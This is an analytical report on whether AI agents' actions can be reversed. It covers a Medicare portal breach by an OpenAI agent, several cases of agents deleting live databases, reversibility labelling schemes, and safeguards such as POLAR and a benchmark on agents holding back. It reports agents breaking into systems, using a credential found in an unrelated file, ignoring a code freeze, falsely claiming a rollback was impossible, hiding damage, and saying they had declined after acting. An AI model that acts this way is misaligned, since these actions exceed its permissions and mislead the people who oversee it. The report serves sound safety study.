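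Replay can change things that people have already seen. If the repaired filter now blocks a message that somebody read this morning, the message vanishes from their inbox. The system keeps a short digital fingerprint of what it showed each user and compares it with the replayed result. When something the user saw is missing or different, the system leaves an apology in the mailbox with an explanation of what changed and why. It doesn't flag messages that are new or in a different order, since users would hardly notice.

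Users may also have acted on what they read. Someone might have deleted a message because of its contents, which the replay might then change. Brown and Patterson concluded that the system couldn't determine what the user would have done with the new version. Their general design cancels such a deletion, notifies the user, and lets them decide. The guard in the file experiments similarly has a person take over once later work may depend on the mistake.

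A mail server that can't deliver a message normally reports this to the sender in a "bounce", and the sender may then telephone or write to somebody else. Because that would be hard to undo, the system delayed the bounce. It immediately sent a notice that delivery had failed and that it would keep trying, typically for four hours. If the operator fixed the server within that time, the message still arrived. Once the final bounce had gone out, the system did not deliver the message during a replay, because the sender might already have acted on the bounce.

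The shop could have used the same technique. If it had held the 14:05 refunds and cancellation emails for half an hour, the operators could have stopped all of them, because they noticed the missing table at 14:30, five minutes before the hold would have ended. But customers with genuine cancellations would also wait half an hour.

Unlike most systems, Brown and Patterson's prototype could leave an explanation in the mailbox of everyone who might have read a changed message, because it only received mail and displayed it to its own users. They believed users would accept this, because people already tolerated mail filters that replace suspicious messages with a placeholder. But the explanation can't reach a friend who heard the user read the message aloud, or reverse a decision the user made because of the message.

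### Why disclosure has no inverse

Restoring a backup replaces changed data with the old values, but it can't remove a copy of leaked information that someone else now has. The leak may not have changed the owner's data at all. Recovering from it completely would require everyone with a copy to delete it and forget what they had read. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even when the sender can delete the stored message.

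An OpenAI agent caused a disclosure of this kind in Australia on 19 June 2026. The company had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or passwords, or deleted anything.

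The incident was trivial if judged by its effect on the stored data. An administrator could have reversed the only change in OpenAI's account by deleting the test file. A policy that let agents act alone whenever somebody could restore the data would have allowed this agent to read, because reading leaves nothing to restore.

The agency could still have limited the consequences, for example by changing settings so that what the agent had read was out of date, but only once it knew about the breach. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency's staff didn't see the email for almost 36 hours, and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. Information Age adds that the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The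 Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was extremely concerned and thought the company had taken too long to reveal it.

How much compensation can achieve depends on the kind of information. Changing a stolen password makes it useless to the thief, and a bank can replace a card number, but a patient can't replace a diagnosis. The Medicare agent appears to have read mostly information whose value Services Australia could reduce, so the harm was probably small. If it had read patients' records, the database would still have been intact, but the agency could have done almost nothing to reduce the harm.

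The breach led to a government taskforce and a rapid review by several agencies, and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal controls. These measures may prevent another breach, but they don't retrieve the data the agent read. OpenAI presumably had a copy when it contacted Services Australia, since it discovered the breach by reviewing records of its agents' runs. It could delete that copy, but Services Australia would have to trust OpenAI's assurance that no others existed.

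## What happened when AI agents destroyed data?

AI agents have wiped live databases, though the one that broke into the Medicare portal deleted nothing. In the four cases with accounts detailed enough to compare, people recovered most or all of the data, but in two of them the backups the owner was relying on had also disappeared. News outlets also blamed an agent for the loss of a Swedish television series, probably wrongly.

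### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 it had an AI agent doing routine work in its staging (test) environment. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what happened next:

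1. The agent found that a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway.
2. To send Railway that command, it needed an API token, a kind of password for programs. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
3. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web addresses, but anyone holding it could also delete storage. Crane had not known this.
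4. The agent sent a single deletion command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. Nine seconds later, the live database was gone.

The backups seemed to have been deleted along with the data. PocketOS relied on Railway's volume backups, which Railway kept in the same volume as the data. Railway's documentation mentioned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The most recent copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old.

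The rental companies had no record of the drivers who arrived on Saturday morning to collect their cars. Crane loaded the old copy so the companies could work again, then spent the day helping them rebuild three months of bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still charging them.

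When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover any of the data, so early reports described a heavy loss. Tom's Hardware wrote that months of essential data had been wiped out. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists significant data loss and doesn't mention a recovery.

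Railway recovered the data about two days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets data back* (2026) quotes a post in which Crane relayed the news from Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that both men confirmed the recovery. Railway's Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that PocketOS has all its data back. The early reports were right about what data Crane had on Saturday, but the missing months were later recovered.

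Crane and Cooper both say the restore took 30 minutes once they were in touch, but recovery came about two days after the deletion. A partial service ran from the old copy in the meantime. The OECD entry's "30-hour outage" is probably the time that had passed when Crane wrote his post. It is unclear why the recovery did not start sooner, since Crane had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes and quotes a reply from him.

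Railway could recover the database because it keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion command also made PocketOS's backups look unavailable on its screen. Neither he nor Crane says what happened to bookings that rental companies had entered in the old copy since Saturday, which somebody would have had to merge with the recovered data.

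Railway kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours and offered an undo button, but the command that the agent sent deleted the volume immediately. A careful customer could easily have thought that all of Railway's deletions were reversible, because those made through the website were, and Abdelwahab had described the delay as the default in an earlier article. Railway has since added the delay to that command too.

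Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered a way to limit what a token could do. Crane writes that it did not. Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make clear which one to choose. Either way, PocketOS had stored a token that nobody there knew could delete its live database.

### Could another Railway customer expect the same rescue?

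Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same command while trying to repair a database that wouldn't start. In antjanlaban (2026), *Postgress volume lost*, the customer asked whether Railway had any copy. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the discussion ended there. Railway later recovered PocketOS's volume, which suggests the employee may have been wrong. The employee might have relied on the documentation without checking the off-site copies, or the customer's volume might have had no usable copy.

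PocketOS also had much more publicity. Crane's post had over 6.8 million views within days, and Railway's chief executive got personally involved. An organisation deciding how far to trust an agent shouldn't assume its own loss would get the same attention.

The rescue also depended on what the command had deleted. A later customer, docrocket-mad, lost a set of tables to a command run inside the database and asked Railway to check its disaster backups (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*). The accepted reply was that those safeguards cover the deletion of a volume, but not a valid database command on a volume that is still intact. They would not cover the imaginary shop's missing orders table. The customer complained that Railway's article about PocketOS had made the protection seem wider.

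### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. He spent nine days building an app by describing what he wanted to an agent from the programming platform Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. A file in the project also prohibited changes without explicit permission, according to Analytics India Magazine. The agent nevertheless ran a command that wiped the live database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

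When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent said that it had destroyed every earlier version and that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases. Analytics India Magazine reported that nobody could reverse the deletion. But on 19 July, the day after he announced the loss, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked (post reproduced in the AI Incident Database). Fortune (2025) calls this a manual recovery, which probably means that Lemkin ran the rollback himself, as the engineer Vanlightly describes.

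Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, already contradicted the agent by explaining that a rollback reverses database changes. It also warned that a rollback discards everything done since the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits. Lemkin may therefore have lost some later work, although he does not mention any.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. At the time, Replit did not automatically separate the development database from the live one, so an agent building the app could reach real data. This lack of separation may also have made the recovery possible, because the guide describes rollback as a feature of the development environment. The evidence that the agent made a false statement and that the rollback succeeded comes mainly from Lemkin's posts.

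### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

The main source for the next case is *How I Dropped Our Production Database* by Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs DataTalks.Club. Its course platform held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. To save $5 to $10 a month, he put that website in the same setup as the course platform, against the agent's advice.

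That setup used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a "state file" listing everything it manages, and Grigorev had left this file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to create duplicates. Grigorev noticed, stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

While the agent worked, Grigorev copied over an archive containing the missing file from the old computer. The agent unpacked it, so Terraform's list now contained the real course platform. The agent then proposed to stop deleting duplicates one at a time and use Terraform's "destroy" command, which deletes everything on the list. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. At about 23:00 on 26 February, the command deleted the database, the servers and the network.

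Grigorev expected to find a snapshot from 02:00 that morning, since AWS made one every night. AWS's records showed that it had made one, but he could see none in his account because the same command had deleted them. He paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and AWS's staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

He reports that AWS restored everything, including more than 1.9 million rows in one table, but he doesn't say when the recovered snapshot was taken. If it was the one from 02:00, anything that students submitted over the next 21 hours would be missing. He thought that without AWS's hidden copy, he might be able to reconstruct the current course but not the older ones.

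Fortune (2026) attributes the accident to a small mistake in setting up the new laptop. Grigorev blames himself for relying on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested.

### A personal website, July 2026

A case from July 2026 rests on a single Reddit post, which the Russian security news site SecurityLab summarised in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026). A developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live database and let it run commands and correct the database's structure. The task was to rework some pages comparing software tools.

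The agent used Prisma, a program that manages the structure of databases, and ran a command called "migrate diff". Despite the command's harmless-sounding name, Prisma may need to empty and rebuild a disposable "shadow database" to make the comparison. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database to use as the shadow database.

Prisma emptied all 22 tables, which held nearly 130 tool entries, as well as users, reviews and ratings. It then rebuilt the structure from outdated instructions, so two tables disappeared. The episode took about ten minutes. The agent stopped to check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was at fault.

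The developer recovered most of the information from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site and re-enter data. SecurityLab doesn't say how long this took. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Prisma's Madden (2026) announced a version of the tool without a shadow database, so the company evidently considers that design part of the problem.

### A series that an agent probably didn't delete

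In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge*, a month before its premiere. Its unnamed sources said that the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed the claim that many hundreds of days of work were gone. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about any AI.

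TV4 then investigated and found that human error was the cause, that no AI was involved, and that a backup had failed (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). The original recordings survived, so editors could re-edit the season, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027.

Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed from the start. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* blamed an agent in its headline and gave TV4's denial further down. TV4 has an interest in how the incident is reported, but it is the only named party so far to describe an investigation. The case is good evidence that a backup failed, but it doesn't establish that an agent made a mistake.

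Users can also blame an agent too soon. After an outage at Railway in May 2026, a customer reported that Railway's own AI agent had swapped a full volume for an empty one (siriuswitje, 2026, *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one*). About a week later, support staff replied that all the data was still on the volume and that the outage had damaged the database's transaction log. The customer was still trying to get the database running.

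### The cases side by side

| Case | What the agent was asked to do | What was lost | Undo that people expected | What they recovered | Time to recover | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Routine work on a test system | Live database and its visible backups | Railway's volume backups | All of it, according to Railway | About two days | Founder and provider |
| Replit and SaaStr | Build an app, with changes frozen | Live database | None, once the agent had ruled out a rollback | The database, by rollback | About a day after Lemkin announced the loss | User; Replit confirms the deletion |
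| DataTalks.Club | Delete duplicate cloud resources | Course platform, database and visible snapshots | Nightly snapshots | The database, from a copy AWS held | 24 hours | One person |
| Personal website | Rework some pages | Contents of 22 tables | Backups | Most of it | Unknown | One Reddit post |
| Swedish television series | Probably no agent involved | Finished edit | A backup, which failed | Raw footage only | Premiere moved to 2027 | Unnamed sources blame an agent; TV4 denies it |

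The owners of PocketOS and DataTalks.Club lost the backups they knew about, then recovered their data from copies they didn't know their providers had. They had overestimated the protection from their own backups and underestimated the protection from their providers. They could hardly have planned to rely on the providers' copies, since they also had no access to them.

### Do agents make different mistakes from people?

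Most of the damage happened during attempts to fix a problem, as it did at GitLab in 2017, when an engineer deleted the wrong database while repairing a replica. The Railway customer antjanlaban was repairing a database that would not start, PocketOS's agent was trying to fix a credential, and Grigorev's agent was cleaning up after an earlier mistake. GitLab's engineer had confused two servers, and a programming error made the University of Cambridge's restore test overwrite the live system. Both cases weaken Abdelwahab's argument that people know the difference between a live system and a test system, whereas agents often don't.

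The speed of a deletion depends on the command, whether a person or an agent runs it. A GitLab engineer stopped a command after a second or two and had still deleted about 295 of 300 GB. Reports about agents often stress how fast they destroy data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, for example, describes an allegation against Claude Code that works out at about 466 files a second. Watching an agent and being ready to interrupt it offers little protection against a command as fast as the one at GitLab.

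The bigger difference between agents and human engineers may be how quickly agents move from a problem to a drastic solution. GitLab's engineers had struggled with the replica for about half an hour before the accident, and a colleague could have objected at any point. PocketOS's agent encountered a mismatched credential and deleted data without asking anyone. Still, a pause helps only if the person watching understands what is about to happen. Grigorev read his agent's proposal to use "destroy" before the command ran and saw nothing wrong with it.

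Credentials that give access to backups are also an old problem. GitLab's engineers had enough access to empty both the primary database and its replica. In two of the four agent cases, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the deletion removed the backups the customer could see. In both, the data survived in a copy that the customer's credentials couldn't reach, as it did at UniSuper.

The PocketOS incident was new in that the agent used a credential nobody had given it for the task. People sometimes borrow passwords too, but a developer who found a token in an unrelated file would probably ask what it was for. An agent that may read a company's files can use any working credential it finds there, so its real permissions are the ones its owner granted plus whatever those credentials allow. The other three agents used access that their users had deliberately given them or that came with the platform,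 so only one case supports this difference between agents and people.

Both agents were wrong about whether the data could be recovered. Replit's agent ruled out a rollback that worked. PocketOS's agent called its deletion the most irreversible action possible, but Railway later reversed it. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. Crane presents this message as a confession, but it's weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards, in reply to a question, and the explanation can be plausible but wrong.

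Agents aren't always wrong about the damage they cause. Claude Opus 5 reported the loss of the personal website's data promptly and, as far as the developer's account shows, correctly. Its report is also evidence against Abdelwahab's claim that people stop and ask for help after a mistake while agents tend to keep going. But SaaStr says that Replit's agent tried to hide what it had done, and two cases are too few to show which behaviour is more common.

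People also misjudge what they can recover. GitLab's staff thought they had daily exports, and a Railway employee told antjanlaban that a deletion was permanent, although a similar deletion turned out to be recoverable. GitLab's engineers found their mistake by opening the storage folder themselves, but Lemkin was building without a developer, and the agent advising him on recovery was the one that had deleted his data.

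A false statement that recovery is impossible can itself cause a loss. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started re-entering the records by hand, and a rollback would then have erased more work with each day that passed. A false assurance that an action is reversible does its harm earlier, by encouraging somebody to allow the action.

Two of the agents had also ignored written instructions. Lemkin had banned changes, and PocketOS had told its agent never to guess. GitLab's engineer broke no such rule, but ran a permitted command on the wrong machine. So an organisation that would trust an employee to respect a code freeze can't assume that an agent told to respect one will do so.

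### Why do these cases give no failure rate?

All four cases ended with most or all of the data recovered, but they don't show how often agents' mistakes can be undone. People who restore a database without trouble seldom write about it, and journalists would rarely cover it if they did. If Railway had restored PocketOS's volume within half an hour on Friday afternoon, Crane would have had little reason to publish a long account of the loss.

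The stories that spread also tend to be about small tasks that led to large losses. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* is typical. If the professor had recovered the notes from the recycle bin a minute later, few people outside the law school would have heard about the deletion.

Larger collections have the same problem, because nobody has counted how often people needed to undo agents' mistakes. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security company Cyera, gathers 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker. Suppose nobody could undo the damage in any of them and there were no other failures. The undo failure rate would be 1.9% if people had needed to undo agents' mistakes 10,000 times in the same period, but 47% if they had needed to only 400 times.

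Some permanent losses go unreported as well. The deletion antjanlaban described appeared only in a support forum, and a company that loses customers' data has good reason to keep quiet. People may also be more willing to write about a loss that ended well, as Grigorev did, than about one that ruined their business. No one knows whether failed recoveries or easy ones go unreported more often.

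## Can people or models tell in advance which actions can be undone?

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of 998,481 agent tool calls were irreversible, but this is a prediction based on reading the calls. Nobody has counted how often people fail to undo agents' mistakes. A company that lets an agent act alone whenever an action is reversible relies on the same kind of prediction. Labelling studies suggest that these predictions are fairly consistent for actions that change nothing and for actions that are plainly final, but much less consistent for the actions in between, where the decision to rely on undo matters most.

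### What the 0.8% figure measures

Claude classified each tool call separately, given the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point but not what happened next. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications against internal data where possible, but its staff could not inspect customers' data for privacy reasons. On a related question, Claude often reported that a person was involved in a tool call when nobody was.

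The figure could be wrong in either direction. Some of the emails and payments were probably part of tests and had no real consequences, but Claude also had no information about whether a deleted file had a working backup. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files, so the irreversible share may be higher in other kinds of work. Long tasks with many small edits also contribute more calls to the sample than short tasks.

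Checking each call separately can also miss harmful combinations. Suppose one agent at the imaginary shop deletes old backups to save space, which does no harm while the orders table exists. The next day, another agent deletes the table, which seems safe because the shop makes backups. Each deletion looks recoverable alone, but together they destroy the orders.

Even if Claude classified every call correctly, failed undos would add to the total. Suppose 60% of calls change nothing, such as reading a file. That leaves 39.2% of calls that change something and appear reversible. They would add as many unrecoverable actions as the 0.8% already labelled if the undo failure rate were

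0.008 / (1 − 0.60 − 0.008) ≈ 0.020

or about 2%. In Anthropic's sample, that is about 8,000 failures among 391,000 calls, in addition to the 8,000 calls that appeared irreversible.

Most of those calls were not mistakes, so nobody needed to undo them, but the comparison still holds if mistakes are equally common in both groups. If 1% of the calls were mistakes, about 80 of those mistakes would be irreversible from the start, and 2% of the other 3,900 or so mistakes would add about 80 more.

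The 60% is an assumption. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute in which tools that take actions rose from 27% to 65% of agents' tool use in 16 months. If the 65% applied to Anthropic's sample, only 35% of calls would change nothing. The table shows how the result depends on this share.

| Calls that change nothing | Calls that change something and appear reversible | Undo failure rate that would double the 0.8% |
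|---|---|---|
| 35% | 64.2% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| 80% | 19.2% | 4.2% |

These failure rates are low. The evidence on restores after ordinary mistakes is consistent with failure rates from a few percent to about a third, although undoing a small edit to a program probably fails much less often than restoring a database. If 60% of calls changed nothing and the failure rate were 10%, about 4.7% of all calls would be unrecoverable, almost six times the published figure.

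### Schemes for classifying actions

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes:

- **Idempotent** actions, as they use the term, change nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file.
- **Reversible** actions have an exact inverse. Creating a file is reversible because deleting it returns everything to how it was.
- **Compensable** actions have no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable, usually at a cost.
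- **Irreversible** actions can't be compensated at an acceptable cost. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data that has no backup.

Zhai and colleagues tested how useful the classes are by having users change their minds while an agent was working. One version of the agent used the classes to find the earliest action that conflicted with the new request, and went back only that far. Another started over. They scored about the same, 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, but the first discarded 0.78 completed steps per run and the second 11.41. Correct labels can therefore save a lot of work. But the tools were simulated and the researchers had assigned their classes beforehand, so the experiment could not measure how often such labels are wrong.

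Zhai and colleagues also propose a reversibility ratio for each task:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all available tools

If a shop's agent has eight tools and six of them are idempotent or reversible, then ρ, the share of such tools, is 0.75. They argue that at least a quarter of the agent's actions would then be hard or impossible to undo. That follows only if the agent uses all its tools equally often, and an agent might call the file-reading tool a thousand times and the payment tool once.

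The schemes also disagree about common actions. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible, and so do Waghmare and Sufi. A company could let an agent send emails unsupervised under one scheme and forbid it under another.

Waghmare and Sufi use five classes and suggest a policy for each. The examples in the table are from the imaginary shop.

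| Class | Condition | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone | Look up an order |
| R1, restorable | Somebody has recorded the earlier state, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Edit a private draft after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable result at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Book a courier who charges a fixed cancellation fee |
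| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Change a colleague's access rights |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the result | Never act alone | Email a customer |

A call with several effects takes the class of the most serious one, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. The classes assume that the tool does what the caller asked, so they don't cover faulty tools. They also leave out incidental notifications. An edit to a shared document can count as restorable even if it automatically sends everyone who follows the document an email that can't be recalled.

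### What "destructive" means in tool hints

Most agents don't come with a list of such classes, but they may have the hints that developers attach to tools under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools. One hint marks a tool as read-only. If the tool isn't read-only, another marks it as destructive or merely additive. Two more indicate whether repeating a call is safe and whether the tool deals with the outside world. A program may skip its confirmation request for a read-only tool and show a warning for a destructive one (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

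Whether an action is destructive doesn't determine whether anybody can undo it. The owner of a deleted file may have a good copy, but the sender of an email can't take it back, even though sending it destroys nothing. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), annotators disagreed about whether five of 60 tools were destructive, and all five involved actions that they judged reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project.

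The same paper also shows how hard it is to find destructive tools automatically. In 40 randomly chosen code repositories, two coders identified 319 destructive tools. A program designed to extract and flag such tools flagged 54 of them, missed 131 completely, and listed the other 134 without flagging them as destructive.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool without hints counts as potentially destructive. But a developer can set a hint wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, and nothing in the standard would stop a tool marked read-only from deleting files. *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the protocol's programmer documentation, warns against ever basing decisions on hints from an untrusted source.

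Few tools come with useful information about whether their actions can be undone. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a July 2026 census of 98,291 tools. Developers had filled in the destructive hint for 65.8% of them, but most of those tools were also marked read-only, which made the hint irrelevant. The hint applied to only 12.9% of all tools, and 3.1% were marked as destructive.

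### How well do labels agree?

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools in a registry and compared their classes with MCP hints. The tools came from 20 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. They found comparable hints for 481 tools and translated these into their own classes, treating a read-only tool as R0, for example, and one that changes something in the outside world as R4. The two sets of labels differed for 118 of these tools, or 24.5%. The hints were more cautious for 85 and less cautious for 33.

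The overall agreement looks better than it is because most tools in the registry change nothing. Of the 363 matches, 280 were tools labelled R0 in both sources. Of the 178 comparable tools in a higher registry class, the hints matched that class for only 83, or 47%.

If agents had to ask before any action in R2 or above, relying on the hints instead of the registry would exempt 20 tools that need approval under the registry and require approval for 41 that don't. The most worrying differences involve ten tools that are read-only according to the hints but irreversible according to the registry. Establishing which label is right would require checking each tool separately.

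Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, because no combination of hints lets a developer mark an action as R2, meaning reversible for a fee.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the registry's labels and left two undecided for lack of evidence about how the tools worked. Sufi agreed with the registry on 75 of the other 148 (51%), chose a higher class for 67 and chose a lower one for six.

| Class in the registry | Labels rated | Same class | Higher class | Lower class |
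|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2, compensable | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3, hard to recover | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4, irreversible | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The labels matched for 85% of the tools at the two ends of the scale but for only 21% of those in the middle three classes. The match was poorest in R1, the only class where an agent may change things without asking because somebody can undo the change. The review moved 30 of the 31 tools in R1 to a class that normally requires approval.

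The sample deliberately included every tool in R1 and R2, so 51% understates agreement across the whole registry. Weighting each class by its actual size gives about 74%, mostly because so many tools in the registry change nothing.

None of these percentages measures accuracy. Sufi, a coauthor of the paper, rated only nine of the tools individually and approved AI-proposed ratings for the other 139 in batches. AI had also helped to draft the registry, so the comparison is largely between two sets of AI-assisted judgements. Waghmare and Sufi say that it isn't evidence of independent agreement and that the three-person study they first planned did not take place. At least one of the AI's proposals was wrong. It rated a browser search tool as having no effect because it had overlooked an option for saving the results to a file.

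The disagreements between the registry and the review came from different assumptions about whether outsiders would notice a change, who could reverse it, and whether to allow for the recovery itself going wrong. Reading the tool's description more carefully would not settle these questions, because the answers depend on where a company uses the tool.

Waghmare and Sufi also ran 738 checks on the program that applies their rules, and it gave the expected class every time. But they had derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show that the program follows the rules but don't test whether the rules are right. Their recovery experiments were a better test of the labels. In one, the registry's R1 label for saving a version in Git did not hold when a merge was unfinished.

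### POLAR: searching for an undo before acting

Instead of giving each tool a fixed class, a program can look for a specific way to undo the action an agent is about to take. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tried this with simulated customer service agents. A person first writes down how each tool's effects could be reversed, and with what confidence, *w*, between 0 and 1. When an agent proposes an action, POLAR looks up the possible reversals, checks them against the current records and scores each step:

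- If another tool exactly reverses the step, the score is *w*.
- If the step is reversible only under some condition, the score is *w* when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- If a reversal leaves a loss, such as a fee, the score is *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance.
- If the step uses up something irreplaceable or affects somebody outside the system, the score is 0.

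An action's score is the lowest score among its steps, and POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80. Suppose the shop's agent is about to book a courier, with a confidence of 0.95 that it could cancel. If the cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.10, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and the booking goes ahead. If the fee counts as a loss of 0.20, the score is 0.76 and POLAR blocks the booking. If the action also includes emailing the customer, its score is 0 whatever the fee.

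The score isn't the probability that an undo will work. Ten steps that each score 0.90 have a combined score of 0.90, so they pass. If 0.90 were the chance of reversing each step, and the steps were independent, the chance of reversing all ten would be about 35%.

Kang and colleagues compared POLAR with a second model that judged each action before the agent took it. They tested six agent models on airline, retail and telecoms tasks, giving 18 combinations. POLAR led to higher average task scores than the judging model for all six agents on airline tasks, but for only one of the six on retail tasks and one of the six on telecoms tasks. It raised scores in eight of the 18 combinations compared with having no safeguard.

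Kang and colleagues compared POLAR with a judging model that normally made two calls for each action and could see the conversation so far. They also print a simpler prompt that asks for a one-word answer, "reversible" or "irreversible", but they describe it as an older version. The judging model was GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a current model would judge.

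Task scores are also a poor measure of whether POLAR recognises irreversible actions. In one test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues switched off every kind of reversal except exact inverses. None of the airline's tools had an exact inverse, so POLAR blocked almost every change. The agent's score still rose by 0.087, compared with a rise of 0.080 with the full version. Much of the benefit may therefore come from stopping a weak agent from making changes at all.

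In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may legitimately request even when they can't be undone. With GPT-OSS 120B, it blocked 150 returns and 103 exchanges, and the average score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR's guidelines even put handing a customer over to a human agent in the group that scores 0.

POLAR gives a reason for each refusal, which a person can check. But it never carried out the reversals it found, and Kang and colleagues call them hypotheses. If the person who described the tools forgot to mention that one of them sends an email, POLAR could approve an action that nobody can undo.

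### Agents that act first and decline afterwards

A correct judgement doesn't help if the agent reaches it after acting. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice a reason to hold back before they act. Language models generated its 263 pairs of tasks and the simulated environments in which the agents carried them out. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one task. The other is nearly identical but contains a problem, such as contradictory instructions or a missing tool, so the agent should refuse or ask a question.

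The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. The models were no more careful when a task asked for a change. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the problem tasks that asked for a change and 61.8% of those that asked only for information. If agents considered reversibility without prompting, they would presumably have been more cautious about changes.

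In one example, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. If they had looked at the new booking first, they would have found the problem without changing anything. Cancelling might have been safe if a suitable seat had been available, so the agent couldn't judge that step without knowing whether the next one would work.

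In 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should have held back (115 runs), it acted and then told the user that it had declined. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in 10.1% and 8.6% of the problem tasks that asked for a change. Both also made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Falsely reporting that no action was taken can make a recoverable mistake permanent. A user who believes that the agent left a booking alone has no reason to reverse anything, and the seat may be gone by the time they find out.

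More information would not have prevented many of these failures, because the agent already had the warning it needed. On tasks where the problem came to light only during the work, 74% of failures happened after a tool had returned the warning and the agent carried on. Models released since then may do better, but newer models don't always get better at holding back. Successive Claude and Gemini models did, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks and worse at holding back.

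### Why the name of a tool is not enough

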